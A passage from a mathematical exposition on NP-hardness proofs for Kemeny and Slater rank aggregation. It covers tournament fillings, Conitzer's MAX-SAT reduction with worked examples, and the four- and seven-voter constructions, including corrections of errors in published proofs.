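So the filling can add backward arcs, as long as it adds nearly the same number to every ranking. In *Hardness of Fully Dense Problems*, Ailon and Alon (2005) describe the filling as noise that grows more slowly with the number of copies than the hardness does. Each additional backward arc in *D* adds *t*² backward arcs in *T*, while a good filling has an error of roughly (*mt*)^(3/2), ignoring logarithms. Since *t*² grows faster in *t*, it exceeds the error once there are enough copies.

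No filling can be perfectly even. *Lower bounds for the parameterized complexity of Minimum Fill-in* (2015) cites a theorem that every tournament with *N* vertices has a ranking that agrees with more than half of the arcs, by a margin of at least a constant times *N*^(3/2). With *N* = *mt*, an error of that size falls below *t*²/2 only when the number of copies, *t*, exceeds some multiple of *m*³.

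### Random arcs

Ailon, Charikar and Newman choose the direction of each missing arc by a fair coin toss. In any fixed ranking, each of these arcs is backward with probability 1/2. If *X* is the number of backward ones, the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for sums of independent coin tosses, gives

$$\Pr\left(\left|X-\tfrac{F}{2}\right|\ge E\right)\;\le\;2\exp\left(-\tfrac{2E^2}{F}\right).$$

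The filling has to be even for all (*mt*)! rankings at once. The probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Since *F* is at most (*mt*)²/2, setting *E* = *t*²/2 makes each of these at most 2 exp(−*t*²/*m*²). There are at most exp(*mt* ln(*mt*)) rankings, so the sum is small once *t* is somewhat greater than *m*³ ln(*mt*). On the order of *m*³ log *m* copies therefore suffice.

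Ailon, Charikar and Newman relied on a stronger result than this calculation requires, namely that feedback arc set is hard even to approximate. For some constants α < β, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which removing a fraction α of the arcs breaks all cycles from graphs in which that takes at least a fraction β. *Lower bounds for the parameterized complexity of Minimum Fill-in* repeats the argument for graphs with a bounded number of arcs at each vertex. There the two cases differ by at least a constant times *m* arcs, whereas in the exact problem they may differ by a single arc. The error from the filling can then be as large as a constant times *t*²*m*, so about *m* log *m* copies are enough. Alon remarks that, with a slight change, the original proof could rely only on the NP-hardness of the exact problem.

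The weakness of this proof is that it relies on coin tosses. An unlucky filling can give the wrong answer, with a probability of at most 1/4 in the 2015 version. A polynomial algorithm for tournaments would therefore show only that NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that polynomial randomised algorithms can solve with a small chance of error. Hardly anyone believes that NP is contained in BPP, but this is a weaker conclusion than P = NP.

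### Quadratic residues

Alon removed the randomness with a tournament from number theory. Its vertices are the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. There is an arc from *i* to *j* if *i* − *j* is a nonzero square modulo *p*. For these primes, exactly one of *i* − *j* and *j* − *i* is a square modulo *p* when *i* and *j* are different, so every pair of vertices has exactly one arc.

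With *p* = 7 the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4, so 0 beats 6, 5 and 3 and loses to the other three. The ranking 6543210 disagrees with 7 of the 21 arcs, and no ranking disagrees with fewer. This minimum share is one third here and approaches one half as *p* grows.

The lemma behind this concerns two disjoint sets of vertices *U* and *W*. Write *e*(*U*, *W*) for the number of arcs from *U* to *W*. Then

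$$|e(U,W)-e(W,U)| \;\le\; \sqrt{|U|\,|W|\,p}.$$

In a tournament with about a million vertices, two sets of 10,000 vertices have 100 million arcs between them, and the numbers of arcs in the two directions differ by at most about 10 million. To extend this to rankings, Alon cuts a ranking in the middle and applies the lemma to its top and bottom halves, then cuts each half in the middle, and so on. Exactly one cut separates each pair of vertices. Summing the bounds over the roughly log₂ *p* rounds of cutting shows that the numbers of forward and backward arcs in any ranking differ by at most *p*^(3/2) log₂(2*p*).

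The construction picks a prime *p* between *mt* and 2*mt*, places the blocks of copies inside the quadratic-residue tournament, and overwrites the arcs between two blocks wherever *D* has an arc. Overwriting removes some of the evenly spread arcs, but the same lemma limits the damage. Alon starts from graphs with at most three arcs into and three out of each vertex, for which feedback arc set is still NP-hard. The method works for them if

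$$t^2 \;>\; 13\,p^{3/2}\log_2(4p).$$

If *t* = *m*^*c*, the left side grows like *m*^(2*c*) and the right side like *m*^(3(*c*+1)/2), apart from the logarithm, so any exponent *c* above 3 works for large enough graphs. Alon takes *c* to be at least 4. With the constants in the inequality, *c* = 4 works only for graphs with at least about 20 million vertices, but *c* = 16 works for every graph with three or more. The reduction stays polynomial for any fixed exponent, so the theorem follows from the NP-hardness of feedback arc set alone.

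A tournament can be written as a table with +1 where the row vertex beats the column vertex and −1 where it loses. Alon notes that the argument works with any family of such tables whose rows are nearly orthogonal, meaning that any two rows agree in about half of their entries, so the tournaments need not be defined using squares. *A constructive solution to a problem of ranking tournaments* (2019) describes quadratic-residue tournaments as almost the only explicit examples known until then, and constructs exponentially many others from combinatorial designs.

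### Parity checks

Charbit and colleagues fill each gap between two blocks separately. Each block has *t* = 2^*z* copies, where *z* is divisible by three, and they label these copies with the subsets of {1, …, *z*}. To fill a gap, they orient the arc between two copies according to whether their subsets have an even or an odd number of elements in common. Inside a block, all arcs run from earlier to later copies, so a ranking that keeps the block in order has no backward arcs within it.

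In the corresponding table of +1s and −1s, any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows. So for any *w* columns, the absolute values of the *t* row sums add up to at most *t*√*w*. Without any cancellation, the total would be *tw*.

A ranking places each vertex of one block somewhere among the vertices of the other, and the number of backward arcs at that vertex depends on the sum of its row up to that point. To bound these partial sums for any order of the columns, Charbit and colleagues divide the columns into *t*^(1/3) groups of *t*^(2/3). By the bound above, each complete group contributes at most *t*^(4/3) over all rows, so the complete groups together contribute at most *t*^(5/3). The incomplete group at the end adds at most *t*^(2/3) in each row, or another *t*^(5/3) in total. Every ranking therefore has between *t*²/2 − 2*t*^(5/3) and *t*²/2 + 2*t*^(5/3) backward arcs in each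 gap.

If *D* has *g* pairs of vertices without an arc, then

$$\left|\frac{f(T)}{t^2}-\frac{g}{2}-f(D)\right| \;\le\; \frac{2g}{t^{1/3}}.$$

The proof uses at least 64*m*⁶ copies, which makes the right side less than 1/4. Like Alon's proof, it relies only on the NP-hardness of feedback arc set. Charbit and colleagues consider Alon's argument slightly more involved than theirs but its evenness bound much stronger, which lets Alon use an exponent just above 3.

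### The four-cycle with numbers

The four-cycle has *m* = 4 vertices and *g* = 2 missing pairs, *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*. The parity-check filling gives the following guarantees.

| Copies per vertex (*t*) | Vertices in the tournament | Cost of one original arc (*t*²) | Largest error of the filling (4*t*^(5/3)) | Error divided by *t*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 262,144 | 131,072 | 1/2 |
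| 4,096 | 16,384 | 16,777,216 | 4,194,304 | 1/4 |
| 262,144 | 1,048,576 | 68,719,476,736 | 4,294,967,296 | 1/16 |

With 64 copies, the error can be as large as the contribution of one original arc, so little can be inferred about the four-cycle. With 4,096 copies, the smallest feedback arc set of the tournament has between 29,360,128 and 37,748,736 arcs. Subtracting 16,777,216 for the filling and dividing by *t*² gives a number between 0.75 and 1.25, so the smallest feedback arc set of the four-cycle has one arc. The general formula gives the 262,144 copies in the last row, far more than this graph requires. For the 20-vertex graph made from the Petersen graph, it gives about 69 billion copies of each vertex.

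### Exact hardness without hardness of approximation

If *D* is large and sparse, a ranking of *T* within one per cent of the optimum may give no useful information about *D*. The filling contributes about *m*²*t*²/4 backward arcs to every ranking, while one original arc adds only *t*², a share of about 4/*m*². Even the larger differences that Ailon, Charikar and Newman start from shrink to a share of order 1/*m*.

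Alon asked whether it is already NP-hard to get within some fixed percentage of the optimum on tournaments. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) gave an approximation scheme for tournaments, which shows that it is not, unless P equals NP. Alon's proof shows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within *N*^(2−ε) arcs of the optimum on *N* vertices, for any fixed ε > 0. A polynomial-time algorithm can, however, achieve an error of ε*N*² arcs.

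### From the tournament to votes

The previous section's construction with one arbitrary starting vote turns *T* into a profile in which every margin is 1, so the Kemeny and Slater rules agree. The Slater score problem is therefore NP-complete even without majority ties. Conitzer also proved this with an explicit reduction from MAX-SAT.

Removing ties makes the election much larger. With ties allowed, the four-cycle used four candidates and eight voters. Filling it up to a tournament with 4,096 copies of each vertex gives 16,384 candidates and, by this construction, up to 134,209,537 voters if the starting vote agrees with at least half of the arcs.

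## Reducing MAX-SAT to the Slater score

The tournaments in the previous section are so large because copies of the original arcs have to outweigh the arcs that fill the gaps. *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2005) gives a reduction from MAX-SAT, a problem in logic, that needs no filler arcs. Nearly every arc is directed for a purpose, so we can calculate the smallest number of backward arcs almost exactly. Conitzer wrote up the reduction as an IBM research report when Alon's proof was still a draft, and the conference version appeared under the same title (Conitzer, 2006).

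The reduction starts from MAX-SAT. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals joined by "or". An assignment makes each variable true or false, and it satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the clause's literals true. Given a list of clauses and a number *k*, MAX-SAT asks whether some assignment satisfies at least *k* of them. If *k* is the number of clauses, this is the ordinary satisfiability problem, so MAX-SAT is NP-hard. Peters (2016), in *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters*, describes Conitzer's proof as a reduction from satisfiability, but the reduction preserves more than the yes-or-no answer, because the number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy determines the number of backward arcs.

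We can assume that no clause contains both a variable and its negation. Every assignment satisfies such a clause, so we can delete it and lower *k* by one.

### Blocks of similar candidates

A set *S* of candidates is a block of similar candidates if every candidate outside *S* either beats all members of *S* or loses to all of them. Conitzer stresses that this depends only on the majority results, so a few voters may see large differences between the members.

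The reduction depends on one lemma: if *S* is a block, then some Slater consensus ranks the members of *S* next to each other.

To prove it, take a Slater consensus that splits *S* into several pieces, and let *Z* be the group of outsiders between two successive pieces. Each candidate in *Z* beats all of *S* or loses to all of *S*. If at least half of *Z* beat *S*, move the upper piece down past *Z*, so that it joins the lower piece. This changes only the arcs between the moved piece and *Z*. At least half of them turn from backward to forward and the rest from forward to backward, so the number of backward arcs does not increase. If fewer than half of *Z* beat *S*, move the lower piece up past *Z* instead, and the same count applies. Either move leaves *S* with one piece fewer, so repeating the step brings all of *S* together.

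The step never splits another block, because the candidates in *Z* keep their order and the moved piece lands between two candidates from different blocks. We can therefore gather several disjoint blocks one after another. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* proves the version for several blocks directly, by counting the pieces of all the blocks together.

In the three-voter proof of 2026, Peters sketches a different argument, similar to the counting of copies in the previous section, that gathers all the blocks at once. Peters treats every candidate outside the blocks as a block of size one and draws one member of each block at random. The drawn candidates stay in the order of the given ranking, and each is then replaced by its whole block. For two blocks *S* and *U* of sizes *s* and *u*, either all *su* arcs between them end up backward or none do. The probability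 that they all do is the share of these arcs that were backward in the given ranking, so the expected number of backward arcs between *S* and *U* is the same as before. At least one draw therefore gives a ranking with every block in one piece and no more backward arcs between blocks than the given ranking had.

The lemma guarantees only that some consensus keeps the block together, and other consensuses may split it. Take three blocks, {*a*₁, *a*₂}, {*b*₁, *b*₂} and {*c*₁, *c*₂}, where each *a* beats each *b*, each *b* beats each *c*, and each *c* beats each *a*. A ranking that keeps every block together must reverse all four arcs between some pair of blocks, so by the lemma the minimum is four. The ranking *a*₁*b*₁*b*₂*c*₁*c*₂*a*₂ splits a block but also has only four backward arcs, two at *a*₁ and two at *a*₂. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra call such rankings "rogue" consensuses. They do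 not affect a proof about scores, which needs only one consensus of the right form, but they matter for recognising a consensus and for deciding who can win.

Once the members of a block are ranked consecutively, their order affects only the arcs inside the block. The block can otherwise be treated as a single weighted candidate, with an arc between blocks of sizes *s* and *u* counting *su* times. Conitzer, who developed the lemma mainly to speed up the computation of Slater rankings, illustrates it with four candidates. Candidate *a* beats *b* and *d*, *b* beats *c* and *d*, *d* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. Since *b* and *d* form a block, the tournament shrinks to a cycle of three, in which the arc from *c* to *a* counts once and the other two arcs count twice. Going against *c* → *a* breaks the cycle at the lowest total weight and gives the ranking *abdc*, with one backward arc.

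### Six blocks for each variable

Let the formula have *p* variables and *q* clauses, and choose a whole number *M* greater than 6*pq* + *q*². Each variable *x* gets a gadget of six blocks with *M* candidates in each. Conitzer labels them *a*, +*x*, −*x*, *b*, *d* and *e*. The arcs among the blocks follow these rules:

- Inside a block, the candidates beat each other in a fixed order, without cycles.
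- Block *a* beats +*x*, +*x* beats −*x*, and −*x* beats *a*.
- The blocks *a*, +*x* and −*x* all beat *b*, *d* and *e*.
- Block *b* beats *d* and *e*, and *d* beats *e*.
- The variables have a fixed order, and every candidate in the gadget of an earlier variable beats every candidate in the gadget of a later one.

The only cycles of blocks are the 3-cycles on *a*, +*x* and −*x*, one for each variable. A ranking can break such a cycle by going against a single one of its arcs, and there are three ways to do it:

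| Order of the gadget | Backward arc between blocks | Value of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| +*x*, −*x*, *a*, *b*, *d*, *e* | *a* → +*x* | true |
| −*x*, *a*, +*x*, *b*, *d*, *e* | +*x* → −*x* | false |
| *a*, +*x*, −*x*, *b*, *d*, *e* | −*x* → *a* | none |

All three orders have *M*² backward arcs, so the gadget alone favours neither truth value. The order with *a* on top, which does not help satisfy any clause, is there only because a cycle needs at least three blocks and a variable has only two values.

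### One candidate for each clause

Each clause gets a single candidate *c*. The arcs between *c* and a variable's gadget depend on whether the variable occurs in the clause and, if so, whether it is negated.

| Variable *x* in the clause | Blocks that beat *c* | Blocks that *c* beats |
|---|---|---|
| occurs as *x* | +*x*, *d*, *e* | *a*, −*x*, *b* |
| occurs as "not *x*" | −*x*, *d*, *e* | *a*, +*x*, *b* |
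| does not occur | *b*, *d*, *e* | *a*, +*x*, −*x* |

The arcs between two clause candidates can point either way. That completes the tournament, which has 6*pM* + *q* candidates.

In every row of the table, *c* beats three blocks and loses to three. A ranking that places *c* above the whole gadget agrees with the three victories, and one that places *c* below it agrees with the three defeats. Both positions give 3*M* agreements, so a gadget has no influence on where *c* should go unless *c* goes inside it. The blocks *b*, *d* and *e* are included to create this balance.

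There are five more positions inside the gadget. The next table gives the agreements between *c* and the six blocks at all seven positions, in units of *M*.

| Literal in the clause | Order of the first three blocks | Above all | After 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd | After *b* | After *d* | Below all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | +*x*, −*x*, *a* | 3 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *x* | −*x*, *a*, +*x* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
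| *x* | *a*, +*x*, −*x* | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| not *x* | +*x*, −*x*, *a* | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| not *x* | −*x*, *a*, +*x* | 3 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| not *x* | *a*, +*x*, −*x* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| neither | any | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With each row down, the number rises by one if *c* passes a block that beats it and falls by one if *c* passes a block that *c* beats. The number can exceed 3 only if the first block beats *c*. This happens when the value of *x* satisfies the clause, meaning that the clause contains *x* and the gadget starts with +*x*, or the clause contains "not *x*" and the gadget starts with −*x*.

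A clause candidate *c* can be inside at most one gadget, and it has exactly 3*M* agreements with each of the others. Its best position therefore gives 3*pM* + *M* agreements with the blocks if the assignment satisfies its clause, and 3*pM* otherwise. Because *c* can gain from only one true literal, the extra *M* is the same whether the clause has one true literal or three, just as a satisfied clause counts only once in MAX-SAT.

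### Three scales

So far we have assumed that each gadget is in one of the three orders with the fewest disagreements. Putting its blocks in a worse order could reduce the disagreements involving the clause candidates, but *M* is large enough that this never reduces the total.

Since each block stands together, the *M*² arcs between two blocks are either all forward or all backward. Each variable's 3-cycle forces at least one set of *M*² arcs to be backward, so every such ranking has at least *pM*² backward arcs between blocks. If it goes against one more pair of blocks, it has at least (*p* + 1)*M*². Compare this with a ranking that goes against just one pair per variable but gets every single arc at the clause candidates wrong. There are 6*pqM* arcs between clause candidates and blocks and *q*(*q* − 1)/2 arcs among the clause candidates, and

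$$6pqM + \frac{q(q-1)}{2} \;<\; (6pq+q^2)\,M \;<\; M^2.$$

So even this ranking is better than one that goes against an extra pair of blocks. A Slater consensus with unbroken blocks must therefore rank the gadgets in the order of the variables, and order the blocks within each gadget in one of the three ways that go against the fewest pairs.

The same reasoning applies to the clause candidates. Going against one more pair of a clause candidate and a block adds *M* backward arcs. The number of arcs among the clause candidates is less than *q*², which is less than *M*. The consensus therefore places the clause candidates to agree with as many blocks as possible. The directions of the arcs among the clause candidates do not matter, because they at most decide between rankings that agree with equally many blocks.

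If *s* is the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies, the smallest number of backward arcs is

$$pM^2 + (3pq-s)\,M + r, \qquad 0 \le r \le \frac{q(q-1)}{2}.$$

All three coefficients are smaller than *M*, so they are the digits of this number in base *M*. The first digit is the number of variables, and we can read off *s* from the second. The third is a remainder that depends on the arcs among the clause candidates.

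Other reductions separate their scales in the same way. Peters's three-voter reduction also uses blocks of size *M*, and its score has terms on the scales *M*², *M* and 1. *Determining a Slater Winner* uses large blocks for the variables and smaller blocks for the clauses, and makes some of the large blocks two or three candidates bigger than the rest. This creates an extra scale between the clauses and the remainder, which the proof needs in order to compare assignments that satisfy every clause.

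### The target score

We can now state the score problem. The formula has an assignment that satisfies at least *k* clauses exactly when the tournament has a ranking with at most

$$pM^2 + (3pq-k)\,M + \frac{q(q-1)}{2}$$

backward arcs. Given such an assignment, order each gadget by the value of its variable and place the candidate of each satisfied clause directly after the first block of a gadget that satisfies it. Place the other clause candidates at the bottom. Even if all the arcs among the clause candidates are backward, the ranking meets the target. Conversely, suppose that some ranking meets it. Then the consensus with unbroken blocks meets it too, so (*k* − *s*)*M* is at most *q*(*q* − 1)/2. Since this is less than *M*, *k* cannot exceed *s*.

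Conitzer counts agreements instead of backward arcs, so a higher score is better. The two numbers add up to the number of pairs of candidates. In terms of agreements, the target is

$$6p\,\frac{M(M-1)}{2} + 36M^2\,\frac{p(p-1)}{2} + 14M^2p + 3pqM + kM.$$

The terms come from the arcs inside the blocks, the arcs between different gadgets, the 14 of the 15 pairs of blocks in each gadget that a ranking can agree with, the 3*M* agreements of each clause candidate at each variable, and the extra *M* for each satisfied clause.

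The target in Conitzer's 2005 report lacks the term 3*pqM*. This appears to be a slip in writing it out, because Conitzer observes in the proof that three blocks of every gadget beat a clause candidate and three lose to it. Without the term, the answer would be "yes" for every formula, because every assignment gives a ranking with at least 3*pqM* agreements between clause candidates and blocks, which is more than *kM* for any *k* up to *q*.

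Adding the missing term repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds. Later work that builds on the reduction does not use the exact constant. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra write the target as *B* + *kM*, where *B* is a baseline computable from the formula. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, say only that the target depends polynomially on the formula and *k*.

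Because *M* only has to exceed 6*pq* + *q*², the tournament has polynomial size, and the Slater score problem is NP-complete even without majority ties. The tournaments are also far smaller than before. We can express the vertex cover problem for the Petersen graph as MAX-SAT by writing a clause "*v* or *w*" for each edge *vw* and a clause "not *v*" for each vertex *v*. If an assignment leaves an edge clause false, making one end of the edge true gains at least that clause and loses at most one other. So some best assignment makes exactly the vertices of a cover true, satisfying every edge clause and one more clause for each vertex outside the cover. The smallest cover has 6 of the 10 vertices, so at most 15 + 4 = 19 of the 25 clauses can be true together. Conitzer's bound gives *M* = 2,126 and a tournament with 127,585 candidates. For the same graph, the general formula of Charbit and colleagues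 gave about 69 billion copies of each of 20 vertices, or 1.4 trillion candidates.

### Two clauses that contradict each other

The smallest formula that no assignment satisfies has one variable and the two clauses (*x*) and (not *x*). Here *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, so *M* must be greater than 12 + 4 = 16. With *M* = 17 there are 6 × 17 + 2 = 104 candidates and 5,356 pairs.

Write *c*₁ for the candidate of the clause (*x*) and *c*₂ for that of (not *x*), and let *c*₁ beat *c*₂. If *x* is true, the following ranking is best:

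+*x*, *c*₁, −*x*, *a*, *b*, *d*, *e*, *c*₂.

| Pairs | Number | Agreements | Backward arcs |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the six blocks | 816 | 816 | 0 |
| between blocks | 4,335 | 4,046 | 289 |
| between *c*₁ and the blocks | 102 | 68 | 34 |
| between *c*₂ and the blocks | 102 | 51 | 51 |
| between *c*₁ and *c*₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| total | 5,356 | 4,982 | 374 |

The arcs from *a* to +*x* contribute 289 backward arcs. Candidate *c*₁ is ranked above *d* and *e*, which beat it, and this adds 34. Candidate *c*₂ is ranked below *a*, +*x* and *b*, which it beats, and this adds the last 51. If we make *x* false instead, the ranking *c*₁, −*x*, *c*₂, *a*, +*x*, *b*, *d*, *e* has the same total number of backward arcs.

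In base 17 the number 374 has the digits 1, 5 and 0. The middle digit is 3*pq* − *s* = 6 − *s*, so *s* = 1, and at most one of the two clauses can be true. To satisfy both, a ranking would need at least 4,998 agreements, or at most 358 backward arcs. The best ranking has 374 backward arcs, which is 16 too many. The extra agreements would have to come from *c*₂, which has 51 agreements with the blocks and would need 68. But *c*₂ reaches 68 only in a gadget that starts with −*x*, while *c*₁ needs one that starts with +*x*.

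The 2005 formula gives a target of 4,896 agreements for *k* = 2. The ranking above exceeds this by 86, so the printed target would wrongly imply that *x* can be both true and false. Adding the missing 3*pqM*, which is 102, raises the target to 4,998.

### From Slater to Kemeny

We construct the votes as we did earlier for odd margins, starting from a single vote and adding a pair of votes for each arc that disagrees with it. The starting vote can rank the gadgets in the order of the variables, each as *a*, +*x*, −*x*, *b*, *d*, *e*, with all the clause candidates at the bottom. If the arcs among the clause candidates follow their order in this vote, *pM*² + 3*pqM* arcs disagree with it. In the two-clause example, that makes 289 + 102 = 391 arcs, so 783 voters produce the tournament with every margin equal to 1.

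When all margins are equal, the Kemeny and Slater consensuses coincide, so the reduction works with the same tournament and only the target has to be converted to a total distance. With 783 voters, each of the 5,356 pairs adds at least 391 to the distance, the size of the minority, and each backward arc adds one more. The smallest total distance is therefore 2,094,196 + 374 = 2,094,570, whereas it would be at most 2,094,554 if both clauses of the formula could be satisfied together. The Kemeny score problem is thus NP-hard for profiles with an odd number of voters in which every majority has a margin of one vote.

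When margins are unequal, Conitzer's lemma on blocks requires that a candidate outside the block receive the same number of votes against every member, not merely the same result. The proof then compares the total margins for and against *S* within the group *Z* instead of counting candidates. Conitzer warns that real elections are much less likely to contain blocks that meet this stricter definition. The stricter definition doesn't affect the reduction, where every margin is 1 and the same result therefore means the same number of votes.

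The number of voters still grows with the formula, roughly as 2*pM*², but the tournament is highly regular. Bachmeier and colleagues reversed two of the arcs at clauses with a negated variable, then used the regularity to produce the same kind of tournament with only seven voters.

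## Producing hard instances with four or seven voters

The reductions so far start from a majority graph and add as many voters as it requires. Many applications, though, have few voters and many candidates. In *Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (2001), Dwork, Kumar and colleagues set out to merge the results of search engines, treating each engine as a voter that ranks a huge number of web pages. They counted at least 24 general-purpose search engines at the time. Proving that it is hard to merge two dozen result lists requires a reduction that keeps the number of voters fixed while the number of candidates grows.

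### Small electorates cannot produce every majority graph

There are 2^171 tournaments on 19 labelled candidates, or about 3.0 × 10^51. Three voters can rank 19 candidates in only (19!)³ ways, or about 1.8 × 10^51, so some of these tournaments are not the majority graph of any three votes.

The same counting argument applies to any fixed number of voters *n*. There are at most (*m*!)^*n* profiles, and the logarithm of this bound grows like *nm* log *m*, while the logarithm of the number of tournaments grows like *m*². Bachmeier and colleagues cite results by Stearns and by Erdős and Moser showing that the number of voters needed to produce every majority graph on *m* candidates grows in proportion to *m*/log *m*.

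A counting argument proves that such tournaments exist, but it does not identify the smallest ones. In a computer search, Bachmeier and colleagues found that three voters can produce every tournament with up to seven candidates and all but 96 of the 6,880 structurally different tournaments with eight. Counting also shows that five voters cannot produce some tournament with at most 41 candidates, but the smallest explicit example the researchers knew of has 603,979,799. They also tested more than eight million random tournaments with 12 candidates, and five voters could produce all of them.

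A hardness proof for few voters therefore has to show that a few voters can produce the particular graphs in its reduction. It cannot use arbitrary graphs and rely on McGarvey's construction for the votes.

### One voter, two voters and opposite pairs

With one voter, the only consensus is that voter's vote. With two voters, each pair of candidates they disagree on adds 1 to the total distance of every ranking. Each pair they agree on adds 0 if the ranking respects their shared preference and 2 if it does not. Both votes respect every shared preference, so the consensuses are exactly the rankings that respect them all.

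If two voters submit the rankings *abcd* and *bdac*, both prefer *a* to *c*, *b* to *c* and *b* to *d*, and they disagree on the other three pairs. Five rankings respect the shared preferences: *abcd*, *abdc*, *bacd*, *badc* and *bdac*. These are the Kemeny consensuses, each with a total distance of 3 from the two votes. A candidate can come first in a consensus exactly when no other candidate is above it in both votes, so only *a* and *b* can. All three questions about a consensus are therefore easy for two voters. The Slater rule gives the same consensuses, because every arc has margin 2.

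Adding two voters with opposite votes leaves all margins unchanged and increases the total distance of every ranking by *m*(*m* − 1)/2. An instance of the score problem with *n* voters therefore becomes an equivalent one with *n* + 2 voters if we add such a pair and raise the target by the same amount. Consensus recognition and the winner problem have no target, so adding the pair is enough. Hardness thus extends from four voters to every larger even number and from seven to every larger odd number, but this argument does not extend it to smaller numbers.

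### Four voters: splitting every arc in two

McGarvey's construction uses a separate pair of voters for every arc. A single pair could agree on many arcs at once, but the preferences they share must be transitive. If both voters rank *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, they also both rank *a* above *c*, whether or not the graph has that arc.

Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by placing a new vertex in the middle of every arc. An arc from *u* to *v* becomes an arc from *u* to the new vertex and another from the new vertex to *v*. We can then sort the arcs into those that leave original vertices and those that enter them. Neither group contains two consecutive arcs, and a separate pair of voters can produce each group.

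Subdividing does not change the size of the smallest feedback arc set. If *F* is a feedback arc set of the original graph *D*, then the first halves of the arcs in *F* form a feedback arc set of the subdivided graph, because every cycle there follows whole arcs of *D* and so traces a cycle of *D*, which contains an arc in *F*. Conversely, if *S* is a feedback arc set of the subdivided graph, then the arcs of *D* with at least one half in *S* form a feedback arc set of *D*, because the subdivided version of every cycle of *D* contains a half in *S*. There are no more of these arcs than there are halves in *S*.

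The four votes are built as follows:

- The first vote lists each original vertex, followed directly by the midpoints of its outgoing arcs, one group after another.
- The second vote lists these groups in the opposite order and reverses the midpoints within each group, but keeps the original vertex at the top of its group.
- The third vote lists each original vertex directly *after* the midpoints of its incoming arcs.
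- The fourth vote reverses the third in the same way, keeping the original vertex at the bottom of its group.

The first two voters agree only in ranking each original vertex above the midpoints of its outgoing arcs. The last two agree only in ranking each original vertex below the midpoints of its incoming arcs. The tail of every arc in the subdivided graph therefore beats its head by 3 to 1, and every other pair is tied 2 to 2.

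If *D* has *m* vertices and *r* arcs, there are *m* + *r* candidates, and the minority counts add up to

$$B \;=\; (m+r)(m+r-1) - 2r.$$

Each backward arc adds 2, so *D* has a feedback arc set with at most *k* arcs exactly when some ranking has a total distance of at most *B* + 2*k*. The Kemeny score problem is therefore NP-complete for four voters. Since all arcs have margin 2, the Slater score problem is also NP-complete for four voters if ties are allowed.

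For the directed graph made from the Petersen graph, with 20 vertices and 40 arcs, McGarvey's construction needed 80 voters and 20 candidates, while the new one needs four voters and 60 candidates. The smallest total distance is 3,460 + 12 = 3,472, where the 12 is again twice the size of a smallest vertex cover, which has six vertices.

### A directed triangle in four votes

Let *D* be the cycle *a* → *b* → *c* → *a*, and let *x*, *y* and *z* be the midpoints of the arcs *a* → *b*, *b* → *c* and *c* → *a*, respectively. The subdivided graph is the cycle *a* → *x* → *b* → *y* → *c* → *z* → *a*.

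| Vote | Ranking | What the pair of voters agrees on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *axbycz* | *a* above *x*, *b* above *y*, *c* above *z* |
| 2 | *czbyax* | the same |
| 3 | *zaxbyc* | *z* above *a*, *x* above *b*, *y* above *c* |
| 4 | *ycxbza* | the same |

Six of the 15 pairs split 3 to 1 and nine are tied, so *B* = 6 + 18 = 24. Every ranking has at least one backward arc, so the total is at least 26. The ranking *axbycz* reaches this minimum, with distances of 0, 12, 5 and 9 to the four votes. There are six consensuses, one for each place where the cycle can be cut, and each candidate comes first in one of them.

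### Errors in the original four-voter proof

*On the complexity of crossings in permutations* (Deng, Brandenburg and Biedl, 2009) corrected the four-voter proof. Peters calls the error minor, and Bachmeier and colleagues mention the correction without describing it. The web version of Dwork and colleagues' proof contains two small mistakes, both of which show up in the triangle.

The first error is in the third and fourth votes. The accompanying explanation places each original vertex after the midpoints of its incoming arcs, but the printed votes place it before them. For the triangle, the printed votes are *azbxcy* and *cybxaz*. With these votes, every arc of the majority graph runs from an original vertex to a midpoint, so the cycle disappears, and the ranking *abcxyz* has no backward arc and a total distance of 24. For every source graph, ranking all original vertices above all midpoints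 gives a total distance of exactly *B*, however many cycles the graph has, so the votes carry no information about its feedback arc sets.

The second slip is that the target leaves out the pairs made up of a midpoint and an original vertex not on the same arc. There are *r*(*m* − 2) of these pairs, and each is tied, so it adds 2 to the score of any ranking. For the triangle with *k* = 1, the printed target is 20 instead of 26. With that target, the answer would be "no" even after the votes are corrected, although removing one arc does break the cycle. Both slips are easy to repair, and the theorem stands.

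Like the proof by Bartholdi and colleagues, this one relies on majority ties, so it does not extend to odd numbers of voters.

### Seven voters: a base vote and three pairs of corrections

For an odd number of voters, Bachmeier and colleagues start from Conitzer's tournament, which has six blocks for each variable and one candidate for each clause.

The first vote is the same starting vote as before, with each gadget in the order *a*, +*x*, −*x*, *b*, *d*, *e* and the clause candidates at the bottom. It reverses only the arcs from −*x* to *a* and the arcs from clause candidates to the three blocks in each gadget that a clause candidate should beat. Three pairs of voters correct all these arcs, instead of correcting them one at a time. The two voters in each pair agree only on a chosen set of arcs, whose margins they change by 2.

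Votes 2 and 3 correct most of the errors by putting every clause candidate above the blocks *a*, +*x* and −*x* of every variable. This is right for each variable that does not occur in the clause. For a variable that does occur, the only error among these three blocks is that the clause candidate now beats the block of its own literal, when it should lose to it. The clause candidate also still has to beat one of the lower blocks. Votes 4 to 7 fix both problems.

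For that to work, two voters must be able to make many repairs at the same time, which requires restricting the formula and slightly changing the gadget.

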